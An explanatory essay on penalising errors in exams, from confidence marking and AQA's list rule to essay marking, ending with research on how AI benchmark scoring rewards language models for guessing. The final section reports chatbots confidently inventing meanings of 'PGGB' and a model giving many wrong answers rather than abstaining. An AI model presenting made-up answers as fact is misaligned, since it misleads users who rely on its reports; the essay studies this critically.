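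This happens because adding up the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total measures how much probability a student gave to the whole set of correct answers. A student who called one of those answers impossible gave the whole set a probability of zero. But the student might have ticked the wrong box by mistake, so a teacher could refuse to accept probabilities below 1%, which would limit the loss on a true/false question to 5.64 marks.

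The logarithmic rule has another advantage when there are more than two options, because its score depends only on the probability given to the correct one. Suppose one student gives the correct option 50%, one wrong option 50% and the other wrong option 0%. A second student gives the correct option 48% and each wrong option 26%. The quadratic rule gives the second student a higher score because the error is spread evenly across the wrong options, even though the first student gave the correct option a higher probability. McCutcheon argues that the logarithmic rule should be at least the clear favourite, although the quadratic rule is more popular.

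Gardner-Medwin chose the marks for UCL's three levels partly because they come about as close as three levels can to the logarithmic measure of knowledge from information theory. The lowest possible mark for an answer is −6, so a confident mistake loses a lot of marks, but a student can recover from it.

### Why prose is different

An examiner can't simply apply these formulas to an essay, because the candidate decides how many statements to make and there is no list of options to supply the *k* in 1/(*k* − 1). The chance that an uninformed statement is true could range from near zero for an exact date to near one for a remark as vague as Metzger's.

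The break-even formula also holds only if every correct answer earns a mark. In an essay, a true statement earns nothing if it isn't on the marking key. Suppose a student is 60% sure that a claim is true and thinks that, if true, it has an even chance of being on the key. The claim then has a 30% chance of earning a mark and a 40% chance of costing *L* marks, so it is worth including only if *L* is below 0.75. If every true claim earned a mark, the limit would be 1.5. The same penalty therefore deters more guesses in an essay than in a multiple-choice test. An examiner can announce the penalty in advance, as some tests now do for AI models, but not the key, so the student has to guess what is on it as well as what is true.

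Markers would also have to agree on what counts as one statement. A student might write that the Treaty of Versailles, signed in 1918, made Germany pay reparations and limited the size of its army. The treaty dates from 1919, but the rest is true. If each true claim earns a mark and each false one loses a mark, a marker who counts the claims separately would give the sentence 2 − 1 = 1 mark, while a marker who treats it as a single false statement would give it −1. Errors in prose also tend to come in groups, because a student with one mistaken belief may repeat it or draw several conclusions from it. The marker has to decide whether to deduct a mark once for the belief or once for every sentence that depends on it.

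Essay writers can show how sure they are by writing "probably" or "I think". But UCL labelled its confidence levels with numbers because words such as "sure" mean different things to different people. A student who writes "probably" might be 55% sure or 95% sure, and unless the marker has set a penalty for hedged mistakes, neither of them knows how many marks such a mistake should lose.

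## The British science rule that a wrong answer cancels a right one

Some questions require a set number of answers, such as "Name two magnetic materials", so a marker can see at once when a student has written too many. Under positive marking, a student could get full marks on a tick-box question by ticking every box. The exam board AQA deals with this in its science exams through the cancellation rule mentioned earlier, known as the list rule.

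### How the list rule works

The rule appears at the front of AQA's *GCSE Physics 8463/1F Paper 1 Foundation Tier Mark scheme* (2023), the marking instructions for an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16. AQA sums it up as "right + wrong = wrong". It applies only when a student lists more answers than the question requires, and examiners ignore extra answers that are neutral. A student who makes at least as many errors as the question has marks gets no marks.

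AQA illustrates the rule with short examples, which it reused in its *GCSE Biology 8461/1H Paper 1 Higher Tier Mark scheme* (2025). The question about planets comes from AQA's booklet for teachers, *Marking and improving student outcomes in AO2-focused questions* (2019).

| Question | Student's answer | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| What is the pH of an acidic solution? (1 mark) | green, 5 | 0 |
| | red, 5 | 1 |
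| | red, 8 | 0 |
| Name two magnetic materials (2 marks) | iron, steel, tin | 1 |
| | cobalt, nickel, nail | 2 |
| Name two planets in the solar system (2 marks) | Neptune, Mars, Moon | 1 |
| | Neptune, Sun, Mars, Moon | 0 |

Acids have a pH below 7, so 5 is right and 8 is wrong. The colours refer to universal indicator, a dye that turns red in a strong acid and green in a neutral solution. Red isn't a pH, but it is consistent with an acid, so AQA ignores it. Green contradicts the 5 and cancels it. AQA also ignores "nail", presumably because a nail is an object, not a material. Tin is a material but isn't magnetic, so it is a wrong answer.

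None of the examples covers a list with more right answers than marks, such as "iron, steel, cobalt, tin" on a two-mark question, where only tin is wrong. AQA's wording means that two errors on such a question always lead to zero, however many right answers come with them. This suggests that spare right answers don't count, so this student should get one mark, not the two they would get if the spare right answer made up for the error. On this reading, the marker in effect scores the worst two answers on the list, rather than the best two as in positive marking.

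A student can't avoid the rule by writing two answers on one line, because AQA's markers treat each numbered line as a single answer. On tick-box questions, an extra tick in a row loses the mark for that row.

Students can still change their minds. On the front of a science paper, AQA (2023) tells them to cross through any work they don't want marked. A student could write four materials, cross out two, and get both marks if the other two are right. AQA's *Exploring common misunderstandings in GCSE science* (2023) includes an example from a question on joining boxes with lines. The student crossed out a wrong line from oxygen and could still get that mark, but left two lines from carbon dioxide and lost the mark for it. The guide explains that the examiner won't know which line the student wants marked.

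### What the rule does to a guesser

Suppose two students have to name two magnetic materials. One gives two answers they believe are correct, and both are. The other lists four materials, two of which are right. Under positive marking, both students get two marks, although only the first has shown that they can tell magnetic materials from others. Under the list rule, the first student gets two marks and the second gets none.

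The table shows how the rule affects a student who guesses. The student has narrowed the options to iron, cobalt, tin and zinc, and knows that two of them are magnetic but not which two. Each mark is the average for choosing answers at random from the four.

| Answers given | Positive marking | List rule |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two | 1 | 1 |
| Three | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Four | 2 | 0 |

A student who writes three answers has an even chance of including both right ones. The list rule gives one mark if both are included and none otherwise, so the average is half a mark. The student does best by writing exactly two answers, as the question asks.

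Those two answers can be complete guesses. A student who is sure of iron and guesses tin gets one mark, the same as for leaving the second line blank, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. The list rule therefore makes students choose between their answers, but unlike multiple-choice penalties, it gives them no reason to leave a blank when they are unsure.

The rule can also give the same mark to students who know different amounts. "Iron, tin" earns one mark because the list isn't too long, and "iron, steel, tin" also earns one, although the second student knows another magnetic material. A milder rule would mark the first two answers and ignore the rest. Someone who listed all four candidates in random order would average one mark, so they would still gain nothing by listing, and the student who added tin after two right answers would keep both marks. But it would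 also hide that student's mistaken belief about tin.

### False statements in an explanation

The list rule doesn't cover questions that ask a student to explain something, because they have no set number of responses. AQA's markers follow separate instructions for each point on the key. "Ignore" means that a statement neither earns nor loses marks. "Do not accept" means that a wrong statement loses the mark for that point even if the student also gives the right answer.

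A question in AQA's 2025 GCSE biology exam asked how measles spreads. Students could get the mark for coughs, sneezes or droplets. Markers ignored vague answers such as "touch", but didn't accept transfer through sexual intercourse. A student who wrote "through coughing and sex" would have lost the mark. In another question, about an enzyme at 90 °C, students could say that heat had denatured or destroyed it, but not that heat had killed it.

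Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* has an equivalent pair of terms. IGNORE labels an error that the marker can disregard, while NOT labels one that cancels an otherwise correct answer. The NOT rule is compatible with the board's general principle that markers don't deduct marks for errors if the marker only withholds the mark for that point, since the student then loses nothing earned elsewhere. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge for language models, has a similar rule that a correct answer mustn't contain anything that contradicts the expected one.

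AQA's guide for students gives two examples of marks lost this way. One student correctly referred to the transfer of electrons, then added "repels protons", which was wrong and cancelled the mark. Another lost a mark by adding the words "into protease". Both errors were part of the explanation the question asked for. Under these instructions, a marker has no reason to withhold a mark for a false remark about something else, unless it contradicts a correct point or appears on the list of unacceptable answers.

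### Positive marking in practice

Pearson Edexcel (2025), another British board, tells markers of an International GCSE biology exam to apply the scheme "positively", rewarding candidates for what they have shown they can do and not penalising them for omissions. The guidance doesn't mention errors. NCFE, which also sets exams in Britain, gives similar instructions and adds that markers shouldn't credit irrelevant material, however impressive it is.

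A Pearson question about smoking and oxygen use shows how little a student may need to write. It is worth three marks, and the key lists seven points that can earn them, including the single word "tar", a build-up of mucus and the narrowing of arteries. On a literal reading, a student could get full marks for "tar, mucus builds up, narrows arteries" without linking any of these to oxygen. The key lists no wrong answers that would cancel a mark, so the student could also add a few false effects of smoking without losing marks.

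But Pearson doesn't ignore every error. Another question in the same exam asked students to plan an experiment on how temperature affects photosynthesis. They could earn marks for saying to keep other conditions constant, such as light and carbon dioxide. A student who also said to keep the temperature the same lost one of those marks. This makes sense, because the experiment can't work if the temperature never changes.

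Pearson's markers also mark crossed-out work unless the candidate has replaced it. If markers ignore errors, this can raise a candidate's mark but not lower it. Under the list rule, a crossed-out wrong answer could cancel a right one if it were marked, so students need to know that AQA's markers will ignore it.

### Judging the whole answer

AQA marks history very differently. Under its *GCSE History 8145/2A/A Paper 2 Section A/A Mark scheme* (2023), the marker compares the answer with descriptions of several levels, starting at the lowest, and chooses the level that fits best. The marker then chooses a mark within that level, partly by comparing the answer with examples the lead examiner has already marked. AQA tells markers to consider the overall quality and not to "pick holes" in small parts that are weaker than the rest.

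The longest question on the paper is whether chance has been the main factor in the development of medicine. It has 16 marks for content, in four levels of four marks each. A basic explanation of one factor, such as Alexander Fleming happening to look at the right dish, belongs in the lowest level. For the highest level, a student has to analyse how several factors are related and reach a judgement, using "accurate and detailed knowledge".

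Accuracy therefore matters, unlike on the SAT essay, but there is no fixed penalty for an error. Suppose a student dates Edward Jenner's first smallpox vaccination to 1786 instead of 1796. The argument about chance doesn't depend on the year, so the mistake would probably make little or no difference to the mark. If the student got most of the facts wrong, the marker could hardly put the answer in the top level. Markers can consider how much an error matters, but students can't work out in advance how many marks a doubtful claim might lose them.

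AQA also uses levels to mark longer science answers, usually worth four to six marks, but a student can get full marks only if no incorrect statement contradicts a correct one. An otherwise perfect six-mark answer with one contradiction can therefore get at most five marks. A second contradiction doesn't lower that limit, although the answer might then fit a lower level. AQA's history instructions don't have this condition.

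### Markers who look for keywords

There is a good case for paying more attention to errors in longer science answers. In *Look at an exam, see a job application*, a column for American biochemists, Kennelly (2012) describes a student asked to name two intermediates of the Krebs cycle, a series of reactions that cells use to get energy from food. The student named three compounds, two of them correct, and got one mark out of two. The student objected that the third answer shouldn't count. AQA's rule would also give one mark.

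According to Kennelly, some instructors respond to constant arguments about marks by giving credit for key words and phrases. They ignore incorrect statements and don't check whether the student has connected the ideas correctly. Students who write "disjointed rambles" then have little reason to stop, whatever the instructor writes in the margin. Kennelly also argues that students who get full marks for listing too many answers have no incentive to develop the understanding needed to commit to one.

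Keyword marking is least reliable when the error is in how the keywords are connected. Suppose a key for a question about enzymes and heat contains "active site", "changes shape" and "no longer fits". A student writes: "The active site of the substrate changes shape, so the enzyme no longer fits." All three phrases are there, but the active site belongs to the enzyme, and the substrate no longer fits it. A marker who only looks for the phrases would give full marks to an answer that swaps the enzyme and the substrate. We would expect this kind of answer from the students Hanson describes, who learn which words go together.

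Kennelly proposes reserving a few marks for well-constructed written answers and going through good examples in class, and expects students to improve, but provides no data. The reserved marks would also encourage students to write more clearly without taking away any marks they had earned for content.

Exam boards have other ways to reward connections between ideas. In its 2023 physics exam, AQA made some marks depend on others. Students could get a mark for saying that a river's water level is lower in summer only if they had already earned one for saying that the level or rainfall varies. Pearson's biology mark scheme pairs each improvement to an experiment with a reason, such as insulating a beaker to reduce heat loss. Neither method requires a penalty for wrong statements, but both make it harder to score with isolated phrases.

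### Where cancelling marks goes wrong

Markers can disagree about whether a statement contradicts a correct answer. JABchem's *General Marking Advice*, guidance for biology markers in Scotland, says that a second answer sometimes negates the first, but it gives "no hard and fast rule" and leaves the decision to professional judgement. Even AQA's example of "green, 5" is debatable, because the question asked for a pH and a marker might reasonably ignore the colour.

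Exam boards also differ over the same phrase. Strictly speaking, cells release energy rather than produce it, because energy can't be created. In 2025, Pearson told markers to ignore "produce energy" in answers to a question about mitochondria, but AQA's *A-level Biology 7402/1 Paper 1 Mark scheme* (2025) required markers to reject it for a question about a similar process. A-level students are older, so AQA may be right to expect more precision. But a teacher who wants to penalise errors would have to make many decisions like this, and students might not know what the teacher had decided.

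AQA tries to make marking consistent by having markers discuss real scripts beforehand and refer unusual answers to the lead examiner. A teacher marking alone can't do this. An exam board could measure how much disagreement the rule causes by having several markers score the same scripts with and without it, then comparing how much their marks differ in each case.

A second problem is that a student can lose several marks for one misunderstanding. The student who wrote "Neptune, Sun, Mars, Moon" may have had a single wrong idea, that any large round object in the solar system is a planet. Under the list rule, the two errors cancel the two right answers, so the student gets zero. A classmate with the same idea who happened to write only "Neptune, Mars" would get full marks.

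In longer questions, AQA often limits how many marks a student can lose for one mistake. In an A-level question about the spread of antibiotic resistance, two of the three marks required students to write about alleles, which are versions of a gene. Markers had to penalise "gene" for "allele" only once, so a student who confused the words throughout would lose one mark instead of two. They also had to reject "immunity" for "resistance" only once. In a chemistry calculation from AQA's *Supporting ITT* (2024), a booklet about training science teachers, a student lost the first mark for forgetting to convert a volume into the right units, but got the next three for working correctly from the wrong number.

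A marker can trace an error more easily in a calculation, by following the wrong number from line to line, than in an essay. AQA's examiners can list common mistakes in advance, such as confusing "gene" with "allele", but not every misunderstanding a student might have.

Students may also write less. AQA encourages this to some extent by telling teachers that the answer lines show the most space students should need. Students who keep writing may contradict themselves. But AQA also wants students to attempt every long question, since any relevant information might earn a mark. The advice is consistent for students who have written nothing or have finished, but less helpful for those who are partway through an answer and have a half-remembered point to add.

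On a list question, that student loses nothing by stopping after two answers, because a third can't raise the mark unless one of the first two was neutral. In an explanation, another statement might earn a mark. Suppose a true statement would earn one mark and one false statement in four would cancel a mark. The student would then break even at 20% confidence, as on the old SAT multiple-choice questions. If every false statement cancelled a mark, they would break even at 50%. Students don't know which errors the examiners have decided to reject, so a cautious student might leave out a point they are 70% sure of.

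## The Battle of Hastings essays in which better work contained more errors

*How to write a good rubric (for humans and AI)*, a January 2026 blog post by No More Marking, describes an experiment with a sample of school essays on the Battle of Hastings. Essays with more false statements tended to get better scores, which is probably the opposite of what anyone planning to take marks off for false statements would expect.

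### Checking every claim

No More Marking is a British organisation that assesses pupils' writing by comparative judgement. A judge compares two essays and picks the better one, instead of giving each a mark. A statistical model then turns many of these choices into a score for each essay.

According to No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects*, 25 schools and just over 4,000 students took part in its first national history assessment. The students, who were in Year 7 (aged 11 or 12), had to explain why William won the Battle of Hastings. Teachers and AI models judged the essays. The AI agreed with the human decisions 77% of the time, compared with about 85% for ordinary writing assessments and 50% for random choices.

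No More Marking had an AI pick out every factual claim in a sample of the essays, decide whether each was true, and give each essay a "truth score". Staff reviewed these scores and thought they were broadly correct, although some facts about the battle are uncertain, such as whether an arrow in the eye killed King Harold. They had expected better essays to have slightly higher truth scores, but the correlation was negative.

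The post doesn't give the sample size or the correlation coefficient, so the relationship could be strong or too weak to distinguish from chance. It also doesn't explain how the AI calculated the truth score. If the score depended on the number of false claims, length alone could produce the result. Suppose every student gets one claim in ten wrong. An essay with ten claims will contain one error on average, and an essay with 40 will contain four. If the longer essays are better, the better essays will have more errors, even though their writers are just as accurate. A negative correlation would be more surprising if the score was the share of claims that were true, because the better writers would have made more errors per claim.

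No More Marking also has a commercial interest in the result. It concludes that teachers should judge essays as a whole instead of using detailed criteria, and it sells a service that does this. The history assessment costs £500 plus VAT. The post's author had made a similar argument about writing almost ten years earlier, before joining the organisation, so the view wasn't invented to sell the service. But it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the experiment and publish the figures.

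### A good essay with the wrong month

The post illustrates the result with two scripts. Script A is the opening of one of the highest-scoring essays, and Script B is the whole of one of the lowest-scoring.

Script A dates the battle to 14 February 1066, but it took place on 14 October. It also claims that Harold's army was "mostly dead, wounded or incredibly tired" after an earlier battle and the journey, which made it "much smaller". The AI flagged all of this. No More Marking thinks the claims about the army are more arguable than the date. "Mostly" is probably too strong. The earlier battle probably did shrink Harold's army, but the army was probably not much smaller than William's.

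The AI found no errors in Script B and accepted everything except the last sentence, which it called unverifiable because the student hadn't finished it. The teachers and the AI judges all preferred Script A, and No More Marking can't believe that any history teacher would seriously disagree.

That is probably right, but the errors may still have had an effect. Script A could be better than Script B and still worse than a copy of Script A with the month corrected. No More Marking could test how much judges care about errors by inserting false statements into some accurate essays and measuring how far their scores fall.

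Script A also suggests why a good essay might do badly in a fact-check. Its claims about the army are part of an explanation of why William won. A student who argues that the march south helped to decide the battle has to judge how much it weakened Harold's army, which gives the AI more to dispute than a simple statement that the army marched south.

### Length, errors and quality

Research on language errors supports the idea that longer essays contain more mistakes. Lunsford and Lunsford's *Mistakes Are a Fact of Life* compares its own count of errors in American students' writing with three earlier counts. The errors were in things like grammar, punctuation and word choice, not facts.

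| Year | Average length in words | Errors per 100 words | Errors per essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 162 | 2.11 | 3.4 |
| 1930 | 231 | 2.24 | 5.2 |
| 1986 | 422 | 2.26 | 9.5 |
| 2006 | 1,038 | 2.45 | About 25 |

The error rate hardly changed, but errors per essay rose more than sevenfold. Someone who looked only at errors per essay would conclude that students had become much worse at writing.

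The table compares different generations, so it doesn't show that better writers make more mistakes. Lunsford and Lunsford cite a 1988 study by Richard Haswell that comes closer to showing this. Haswell found that the number of errors seemed to grow during college even as students' writing matured. Lunsford and Lunsford also suggest that some faulty sentences come from students trying to express complicated ideas.

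Beigman Klebanov and Higgins (2012), in *Measuring the Use of Factual Information in Test-Taker Essays*, studied 2,000 essays from a graduate school entrance exam and found that those with more names of things such as people and places got higher grades. The correlation averaged 0.36 across ten questions, and 0.18 after the researchers adjusted for length, so length did not fully explain the link.

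A research assistant then checked 500 links between names and other details that software had extracted from the essays. Of these, 54% were correct and only 2% were false. The rest were trivial or subjective, or were mistakes by the software. The false links often appeared alongside correct facts about the same subject. For example, one candidate attributed *Little Women* to Jane Austen but described its contents correctly.

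This supports part of No More Marking's explanation, because it suggests that better essays contain more factual material and that someone who makes a mistake may still know a lot. But Beigman Klebanov and Higgins didn't test whether essays with more errors got higher or lower grades, and they found too few errors for a reliable comparison.

In *What Makes a Good History Essay?*, Monte-Sano studied 56 American high-school students who used historical documents to explain why the US dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Factual and interpretive accuracy was one of five features that distinguished the strongest essays. One weaker student wrote that Russia decided to "join forces with the U.S." after the bomb, implying that the two countries had been enemies during the war. Another took Truman's diary to mean that nobody should use the bomb, when Truman was considering which cities to target.

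These errors damage an explanation of Hiroshima much more than getting the month wrong damages an explanation of Hastings. Monte-Sano doesn't report how many errors each essay contained, so the strongest essays could have included several minor ones.

Teaching can also improve accuracy and quality together. De La Paz (2005) taught 70 students aged about 13 to work with historical sources and plan an argument. Those who mastered the methods wrote more accurate and more persuasive essays than 62 students who hadn't had the lessons. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the students who mastered the methods may already have been stronger. *A Historical Writing Apprenticeship for Adolescents*, a later study of 1,029 students by De La Paz, Monte-Sano and colleagues, found that similar lessons improved the weakest readers' historical writing by 0.45 standard deviations and increased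 the length of their essays by 0.60 standard deviations.

This is consistent with the Hastings result. Better teaching may make students more accurate, while the most ambitious students in any one class still make more mistakes because they attempt more.

### Students choose what to claim

No More Marking's main objection to penalties is that essay writers choose which facts to include. If two students don't know the date of the battle, one who guesses wrongly loses a mark, while one who leaves it out does not.

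An essay marker can't tell whether a student left out the date because they didn't know it or because they didn't need it, whereas the examiner of a multiple-choice test can see who skipped the question. The student may deserve some credit for recognising their own ignorance, but may equally have given the date no thought.

No More Marking also argues that strict accuracy criteria encourage short, basic writing. It compares this to the later tactics of the football manager José Mourinho, who reportedly believed that the team with the ball was more likely to make a mistake. AI models can similarly give shorter answers when their training rewards only factual precision.

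The evidence about school essays is mostly anecdotal and concerns language errors. A No More Marking reader recalled preparing for an English exam in 2008 by putting two compound sentences in the first paragraph and writing the rest in single clauses, because they couldn't think and punctuate at the same time under exam conditions. Wilson (2017), in *Assessment of Primary Writing in 2016*, argues that children's writing became artificial and uninteresting when teachers in England had to grade it by features of syntax and punctuation. Conti (2026), in *The New GCSE Writing Paper*, complains that ambitious language now tends to lower a student's mark if it leads to frequent errors, so teachers can no longer safely advise students to take risks.

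The experiments on multiple-choice tests are better evidence that penalties make people leave things out. They don't show how much shorter or duller an essay would become.

### Forty claims against eight

Whether the objection works depends on how the marker uses the errors. Suppose Student A makes 40 claims, of which 90% are true, Student B makes eight, of which 95% are true, and Student C makes 40, of which 50% are true. The table gives average errors per essay, so some figures are fractions, such as B's 0.4.

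| Scoring rule | Student A | Student B | Student C | Who comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of errors (fewest wins) | 4 | 0.4 | 20 | B |
| Error rate (lowest wins) | 10% | 5% | 50% | B |
| True claims | 36 | 7.6 | 20 | A |
| True claims minus false ones | 32 | 7.2 | 0 | A |
| True claims, up to six marks | 6 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| True claims, up to six marks, minus false ones | 2 | 5.6 | −14 | B |

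The objection defeats the first two rules. Neither rule depends on how much a student got right, so someone who wrote a single true sentence would beat all three students. The objection is also a strong argument against giving zero for any false statement. If errors were independent, Student A would keep some marks only about 1.5% of the time, and Student B about 66% of the time.

But the objection doesn't apply to every rule that subtracts marks for errors. If each true claim earns a mark and each false one loses a mark, Student A beats Student B by 32 to 7.2. Student A also gains 0.8 marks on average from each extra claim, so has no reason to stop writing. The penalty would have to be almost eight marks per error for Student B to come first.

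A limit on the credit, which most exam questions have, changes this. Once Student A has six marks, the other 30 true claims earn nothing, but each of the four errors still loses a mark. Even a very small deduction would put Student B first, because both students reach the limit and Student A has more errors. Student A could raise their average score from 2 to about 5.2 by stopping after eight claims, which is the kind of short, safe writing that No More Marking warns about.

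With a penalty of one mark per error, the limit would have to be at least 12 marks for Student A to come first. But with a high limit, students could earn marks by padding their essays with irrelevant facts. Beigman Klebanov and Higgins warn that if software rewarded essays for mentioning more names, candidates might go beyond what they knew and make more mistakes.

A marker could instead withhold credit only for the point that an error contradicts, as AQA does in science explanations. If the marking key included the date, Student A would then lose the mark for getting it wrong but could still get six marks for other correct points.

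### Ignoring the errors

Another reader of the post suggested giving credit for correct facts and ignoring errors, which they said GCSE and A-level geography exams already did. Extending the football comparison, the reader proposed counting the shots on target and ignoring the misses.

Ignoring errors removes the incentive to write less and, without a limit on credit, puts Student A well ahead of Student B. But it also puts Student C ahead of Student B, by 20 to 7.6, although half of what Student C wrote was false. With a limit of six marks, all three get the same score. If we subtract errors without a limit, Student C gets zero. Ignoring errors therefore discards useful information about the student.

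### Errors that undermine the argument

Markers could also penalise only serious errors. One reader asked what should happen if a student thought that Harold had won the battle, or had fought it against Tostig, Harold's brother and his enemy in the earlier battle. No More Marking replied that comparative judgement lets judges distinguish minor errors from major ones.

This works well when the judge notices the error. A student who thinks Harold won can hardly explain why William won. But judges could easily miss a less obvious mistake, and they don't have to explain how much each mistake affected their choice.

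No More Marking recommends that AI judges see each essay 18 times and teachers see it twice, so AI would make most of these decisions. OpRaise found that AI marks were too sensitive to length and vocabulary. If the Hastings judges had the same weakness, some of the longer essays may have scored well despite their errors partly because they were long. OpRaise asked models for marks, though, and No More Marking reports that its AI does better when it compares essays than when it marks them. The comparisons agree well with the same students' scores on other writing assessments, but this doesn't rule out a preference for long essays, because students who write a lot in one assessment probably write a lot in the next.

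The College Board's *AP United States History 2025 Scoring Guidelines* (2025), written for a college-level course taken by high-school students, include a rule for this problem. Because students write under time limits, markers can overlook errors that barely weaken the answer, provided that the "historical content used to advance the argument is accurate".

Under this rule, Script A's wrong month probably wouldn't matter, because the explanation of William's victory doesn't depend on it. The claim that Harold's army was mostly dead, wounded or exhausted is more serious, since the student uses it to explain the result. A marker might still accept the milder claim that the earlier battle and the march had weakened the army. The rule gives students a good reason to check the facts that support their argument, without discouraging them from mentioning others.

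### A quiz beside the essay

No More Marking still thinks that factual accuracy is very important, but it wants teachers to test it with a separate short quiz. Every student would have to answer the same questions, so nobody could avoid giving the date of the battle. In its replies to readers, No More Marking describes an ideal exam as a long series of short questions followed by a couple of completely open essays.

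The organisation expects quiz scores and essay scores to be strongly correlated, as it has found with quizzes on spelling and grammar. It also suspects that the writer of Script A would beat the writer of Script B on ten questions about Hastings, but admits it can't prove this. Giving those questions to the students who wrote the essays would have been an easy way to find out.

A penalty would also fit better in a quiz than in the essay, because the formulas for multiple-choice tests work with fixed questions. To discourage confident mistakes, a teacher could ask students how sure they were of each quiz answer, as UCL did, and leave them free to try out ideas in the essay.

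The quiz would need to count for less than the essay, or at least not replace it. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Assessing extended writing* warns that in a high-stakes system such as England's, teaching would focus on the kinds of questions in the test. Scores on short questions would then probably become a worse guide to how well students write at length.

A quiz can't check the essay itself, either. A student who gets every question right could still invent a quotation or misunderstand a cause that the quiz didn't cover. In a Year 7 class, the teacher can correct these errors in the margin without taking off marks. That isn't enough when other people will rely on the text, because they can't tell from a good quiz score which sentences are false.

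## Telling AI models the penalty for a wrong answer

Developers also use short factual questions to test what their language models know. Most of these tests give no marks for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses will score at least as well as one that abstains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason hallucinations persist. They published a revised version in Nature in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The four researchers, three of whom have worked at OpenAI, propose taking marks off for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question.

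### Why a guess beats a blank

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and none of them abstained. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One real answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

On most tests, a model has no reason to abstain. Suppose a correct answer earns one mark, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. The proof that guessing is best assumes that at least one answer would earn the mark and that there is a finite number of plausible answers. The probabilities that each answer is right must then add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has an expected score above zero. Abstaining always scores zero, so the best choice is never to abstain, however unsure the model is.

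A model with no information about someone's birthday can guess a date and be right about once in 365 tries. Guessing therefore scores about 1/365 of a mark on average, which is more than the zero it would get for not answering.

Results from two OpenAI models show how much this can distort a comparison. Kalai and colleagues gave both models SimpleQA, the factual knowledge test mentioned earlier, without telling them how it would be scored.

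| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got more right, 21.8% against 20.2%. It answered about 62 more of every 100 questions than before, but got only about six more right. So it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

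Giving models a search engine makes errors rarer but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Some questions can't be answered by searching, and guessing on them still scores at least as well as leaving them blank.

### Ten benchmarks

The researchers then checked ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards. Benchmarks are the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, SWE-bench, which asks models to repair software, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult academic questions.

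The exception is WildBench, in which a language model scores replies to real users' requests out of 10. Under the scoring instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user much gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly made-up answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination either. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would get a perfect score.

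The survey is good evidence about incentives on prominent tests in 2025, but it doesn't show how much those incentives changed the models. The researchers argue that developers choose training data and methods partly by benchmark scores. This is plausible, but they didn't compare a model trained on ordinary scores with one trained on scores with a penalty. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy score.

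### Facts that appear only once

Scoring is only part of the explanation, because models produce falsehoods before anyone scores them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every statement in the collection is true. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can't work out one that it hasn't seen. It gives a plausible date anyway, because it imitates the text, which usually states dates confidently. To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen exactly once indicates how many remain unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong,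 because it appears many times in the text. The result applies only to models fresh from pretraining. Later training can teach them to abstain, and the scoring rule matters at that stage.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can see how the test scores errors and abstentions. Under the instruction in their preprint, the model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the break-even formula from multiple-choice tests, except that the examiner picks the confidence threshold first and calculates the penalty from it.

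| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Equivalent credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 |

The preprint gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two-thirds.

The last column shows how to give the same incentive by awarding *t* points for abstaining and none for a mistake, much as Friedman gives his students 20% for a blank. A correct answer, an abstention and a mistake then score 1, *t* and 0. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1, 0 and −*t*/(1 − *t*), the scores under the penalty. Neither step changes which choice has the highest average score, so a model should behave the same way under both versions.

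Researchers had penalised errors in hallucination tests before, but mostly without telling the model the penalty. Kalai and colleagues think this makes it hard to agree on how large the penalty should be. When the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores best. If the question states the penalty, the same model can adjust how cautiously it answers, and could score best whatever the penalty.

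They also want developers to add these instructions to the benchmarks they already use, because a model that does well on special hallucination tests may still lose on most other benchmarks.

### Four frontier models

For the Nature version, the researchers tried this on four leading models of the time, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers each question twice and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains.

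In the table, each cell shows the average score without this check and then with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
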